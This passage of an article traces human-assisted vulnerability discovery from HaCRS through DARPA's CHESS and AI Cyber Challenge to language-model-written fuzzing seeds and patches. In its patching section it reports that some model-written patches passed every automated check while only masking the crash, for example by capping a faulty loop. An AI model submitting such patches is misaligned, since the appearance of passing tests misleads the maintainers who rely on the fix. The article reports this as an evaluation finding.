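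The published paper replaced two of the preprint's case studies, which included the most direct tests of whether people supply better seeds. One used a program that stores song lyrics and rejects certain words. Human and automated inputs reached similar amounts of its code, but the human ones contained forbidden words. In hour-long runs with each set of seeds, AFL found the bug only with the human set. The same test on a calculator program had the same result, after AFL added a symbol that the workers had not tried. The preprint mentions only one run with each set of seeds, so these tests have the same weakness as the main experiment. But they compare the seeds alone, without the differences in processor cores and stored answers that complicate the larger comparison.

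## Has automation replaced the human helpers, as the authors expected?

In "Human Obsolescence", a short section of their 2017 paper, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues predicted that automated techniques would eventually reproduce the intuition that human helpers supply, much as machines replaced workers on assembly lines. They gave no date and did not know what form the techniques would take.

The difficulty, in the authors' view, was that people using a program think about what it is doing and what it could do next, not about its code, even when HaCRS pays them for reaching more of that code. The authors described this as exploring an "abstract state space", which no automated tool of the time did in the same way.

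Two of the paper's case studies suggest what automation would have to do to replace the human helpers. CROMU_00008 is a database with commands resembling SQL, a common database language. The workers combined keywords from HaCRS's suggestions into commands that the program accepted. These commands covered 55.5% of its code. The automated tools covered 12.1%, because they kept finding new ways to enter invalid commands and never reached the database's real functions.

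KPRCA_00028 is an interpreter for an invented programming language called SLUR. It doesn't list the available functions or explain how to write an expression. The workers found function names among the symbolic tokens and worked out how to write expressions. HaCRS then built longer expressions from theirs and crashed the program. AFL without human help never produced a correctly formed expression.

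### The case for lasting collaboration

In the same paper, the authors also suggested, more optimistically, that workers and the machine might become a hybrid "centaur" if each could use the other as an assistant. The term comes from chess, where a centaur is a person and a computer playing as a team. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool*, an article about a later project by several of the HaCRS authors, opens with the claim that the world's top chess player is a centaur.

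Ruoyu Wang, a co-author of the HaCRS paper, argues in the article that human analysts still find most software vulnerabilities, although computers calculate billions of times faster, because knowledge and intuition matter more than speed when a problem is extremely complex. A machine can master the well-defined rules of chess, but software is much more complicated. *Cognitive Aid for Vulnerability Analysis (CAVA)*, a talk about another research project, argues that machines should become more aware of what the analyst is doing, because there are too few expert analysts and automation cannot match them.

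These are good arguments for collaboration while people have abilities that machines lack, but they don't show that machines will always lack them. Shoshitaishvili compared the automated tools of the time to the chess computers of the 1990s, which could sometimes win but were no match for a champion like Garry Kasparov. A computer beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, so the comparison weakens the case that people will always be needed. The researchers don't seem to have held that view themselves. Their project summary, published by UCSB (the University of California, Santa Barbara), describes world knowledge and logical reasoning as things that machines "do not possess (yet)".

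### CHESS and CHECRS

DARPA took up the idea in its Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) research programme. The programme's director, Dustin Fraze, thought of it while watching Shellphish compete alongside its machine at DEF CON, according to a DARPA official cited by Defense One. DARPA's *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2018) set out a 42-month plan for software that would detect when it lacked information a person could supply, present the gap in a form the person could understand, and use the answer to find and patch vulnerabilities. This is a more general version of the HaCRS tasklet.

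Wang led one of the CHESS projects, Cognitive Human Enhancements for Cyber Reasoning Systems (CHECRS), which received $11.7 million. The team wanted to analyse web browsers, word processors and operating systems with help from people ranging from novices to expert hackers. It also wanted the system to learn from them. Shoshitaishvili told Arizona State University that the researchers expected to observe people helping the machine and then automate what they did, either through machine learning or by writing algorithms.

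Published results from the first phase of CHESS are not very encouraging. *ACES Phase I* (2021), a report by Cromulence, the company that wrote the test programs, describes an evaluation in August 2020. Six teams using CHESS systems and a control team of experienced vulnerability researchers looked for flaws in 15 programs and had to submit a working proof of each flaw they found.

| | Control team | Six CHESS teams together |
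|---|---|---|
| Proofs submitted | 20 | 22 |
| Proofs accepted | 14 | 12 |
| Programs with an accepted proof | 11 | 5 |

Eight of the CHESS teams' 12 accepted proofs were for the same program. The comparison is not entirely fair to the teams, because they spent very little time on some of the 15 programs, less than an hour each on two of them. Parts of the CHESS system also could not handle how some programs read input.

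Cromulence does not identify CHECRS among the six teams or report how the systems performed without people. The evaluation therefore can't show whether human help made a difference, which the HaCRS experiment tried to measure. DARPA's *CHESS* page lists the programme as complete but gives no results.

### Basic failures came first

Shoshitaishvili described some of what went wrong in a talk on 19 October 2022 at C3E, a cybersecurity workshop at the University of Kansas. In the abstract, Shoshitaishvili wrote that cyber reasoning systems could now "seamlessly integrate with human agents" but remained "alarmingly fallible in practice". Examples in the slides suggest that the claim about seamless integration was overstated.

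Each CHESS target came with a specification that included its network port, the number other programs use to connect to it. Every specification was correct during training, but some gave the wrong port during testing. Shoshitaishvili explains in *A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems* that CHECRS assumed the specification was right and had no way to tell its human helpers about the problem or let them correct it.

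In another failure, some targets arrived without the file permissions that allow a program to run. Only the system's developers could have fixed this, and they were not the people working with it during the tests. In a third case, a target created so many tiny files that the file system could not hold any more.

HaCRS did not let people decide what to run, and the first two failures show a drawback of that design. A person who can only answer tasklets cannot tell the system that it is trying to contact a program on the wrong port, even if the mistake is obvious.

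Shoshitaishvili also expected human involvement to create new kinds of failure, but the team ran into more basic failures before it could study the new ones. After CHECRS, there was still little evidence about how well people and a cyber reasoning system work together outside the original experiment.

### Language models as helpers

Since then, researchers have automated much of the helpers' job with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text and code that can write both. Shellphish's 2017 table of concepts assigned meaning to humans and program analysis to computers. A language model can work with both to some extent. The CHECRS team had planned to record HaCRS's helpers and imitate them, but nobody had to do this because language models get the ability from general training.

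DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven finalist systems searched for vulnerabilities in real open-source software and patched them without human intervention. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and results in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They found that teams used models to write seeds at the start, when a model read the code that passes input to the program and worked out the expected input format. Teams also used models to write seeds when the fuzzer could not get past some part of the program, which is when HaCRS would have sent out a tasklet.

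The models wrote short Python scripts that generate the inputs, instead of writing the inputs directly. This makes the models useful for images, compressed files and other formats that a person cannot type at a keyboard. The HaCRS experiment had to leave out programs that needed such input.

Shellphish's entry, ARTIPHISHELL, also used models to write grammars, which are sets of rules for producing valid input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), an account by a rival finalist, describes its "Grammar Guy" component. A model writes a grammar, the system measures how much code the resulting inputs reach, and the model revises the grammar accordingly. Shellphish used Grammar Guy for formats such as SQL and web addresses, and spent a large part of its language model budget on it. The workers who learned the commands of CROMU_00008 did much the same thing by trial and error.

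Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the contest's 63 known vulnerabilities, three times each for up to six hours, to see what the finalists added to ordinary fuzzing. The fuzzer found 34. The finalists found 22 that it missed, which the researchers credit mostly to language models. Some of these 22 required input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form.

This result does not show how much the better seeds helped, because most finalists also had models look for bugs and write inputs intended to trigger them. Also, 15 of the 22 vulnerabilities were in tasks where the system knew which code had recently changed and could concentrate on it.

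### Comparing model-written seeds with other seeds

*SeedSmith* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) compared seeds more directly. Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel worked on both this study and HaCRS. SeedSmith automates the way a security analyst writes a seed by hand. Given a function that may contain a bug, a model searches the source code for how input reaches the function and what conditions would make it crash. A second, cheaper model writes a script to produce suitable inputs, runs it, and revises it up to ten times. The inputs then go to an ordinary fuzzer.

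The researchers tested this on 23 known bugs with four fuzzers, running each configuration ten times for 24 hours. These controls are much better than those in HaCRS. Fuzzers that started without seeds consistently found five to ten fewer bugs than those with seeds, which supports the view in HaCRS that seeds matter a great deal.

With the seeds the software projects already supplied, the four fuzzers together triggered 20 of the bugs. With the models' seeds added, they triggered 22, and the average speed-up was between 11.5 and 14.7 times, depending on the fuzzer. Most of this speed-up comes from five bugs, which a model-written seed triggered immediately, before the fuzzer had changed anything. For the other 18, the published times imply an average speed-up of about 1.1 to 2.2 times.

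The models therefore contributed most by doing both the fuzzer's job and the helper's. HaCRS's untrained workers crashed none of the 85 programs on their own. However, nobody told those workers which function to aim for, and they could not read the source code.

The existing seeds still helped find one bug in PHP, a programming language used for websites. All four fuzzers triggered it when they started from the project's own seeds, but none did from the models' seeds alone.

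*SeedAIchemy (2025)* takes a simpler approach, in which a model writes search queries to collect seed files. The paper presents this as a substitute for human security experts and notes that a mistake does little harm, because the system discards any file that adds no coverage. HaCRS could accept work from strangers for the same reason.

It is reasonable to infer that models can now do the job HaCRS gave to Mechanical Turk workers, but neither the AI Cyber Challenge nor the SeedSmith experiments compared models with untrained people on the same programs. The project-supplied seeds in the SeedSmith study are at best a rough substitute for that comparison, since nobody wrote them to reach those particular bugs. Both evaluations also used software with available source code, while HaCRS worked on binaries.

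A more direct test would give a model access to the HaCRS terminal, with the same descriptions and sample sessions that the workers saw. The old contest programs would not be ideal for this, because they have been public for years and the model's training data may include them and their bugs. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge created most of their vulnerabilities specially to avoid this problem.

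### Where people still matter

The clearest evidence that humans still have a role comes from patching. For each of the 63 vulnerabilities, Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two patch-writing systems an input that triggered it and the resulting crash report. Both systems used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers first ran automated checks that each patched program still built, no longer crashed on that input and passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then read the patches that passed.

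Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 vulnerabilities, but the reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of them. The other system's patches passed for 57, and the reviewers rejected its patches for 26 of those. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Another patch fixed an image-processing bug but produced the wrong colours at the edges of the picture.

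The models cost about $341 in total, while the manual review took two person-weeks. Newer models are considerably stronger and probably make fewer of these mistakes. But someone still has to find the remaining mistakes, and a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong.

The finalists' own patches varied a lot in quality. Shellphish's were all correct, while those of two other teams were correct less than a third of the time. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute Shellphish's perfect record partly to strict filtering and partly to which vulnerabilities it happened to patch, so they do not consider the problem solved.

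Models were also unreliable at judging whether security alerts were real. The contest included 13 alerts, eight real and five false. Shellphish's system, which relied on a model's judgement, assessed nine correctly, and the best system got ten right. Accepting every alert would have given eight correct answers. Systems did not have to judge how serious a vulnerability was, so the results don't show whether people are still needed for that.

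People also have to prepare the work and keep the system running. The contest's organisers supplied the code that connects each program to a fuzzer, and Zhang, Park and colleagues list generating this code automatically as a task for future competitions. Unusual build procedures in some projects prevented the finalists' systems from starting properly. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the final, and the rules barred their developers from restarting them. A person with access to the systems could probably have fixed several of these failures, which resemble the ones that defeated CHECRS.

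Models can now write the inputs, but people still set up the work and review the patches. This is almost the reverse of HaCRS, where programs chose the tasks and judged the results while people supplied the inputs. In the three-letter code that HaCRS borrowed, the current arrangement is closer to HCH, the pattern of ordinary fuzzing, than to HaCRS's own C(H|C)C.

They had good reason to automate selection for the task they studied, because a program can measure whether an input reaches new code. It has no equally reliable way to measure whether a patch preserves everything the software should do. In the conclusion of the 2017 paper, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggested that people could help verify automatically generated patches and confirm or reject the results of static analysis, which examines code without running it. Both jobs remain difficult to automate, but they usually require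 the kind of expert whose time HaCRS was meant to save.
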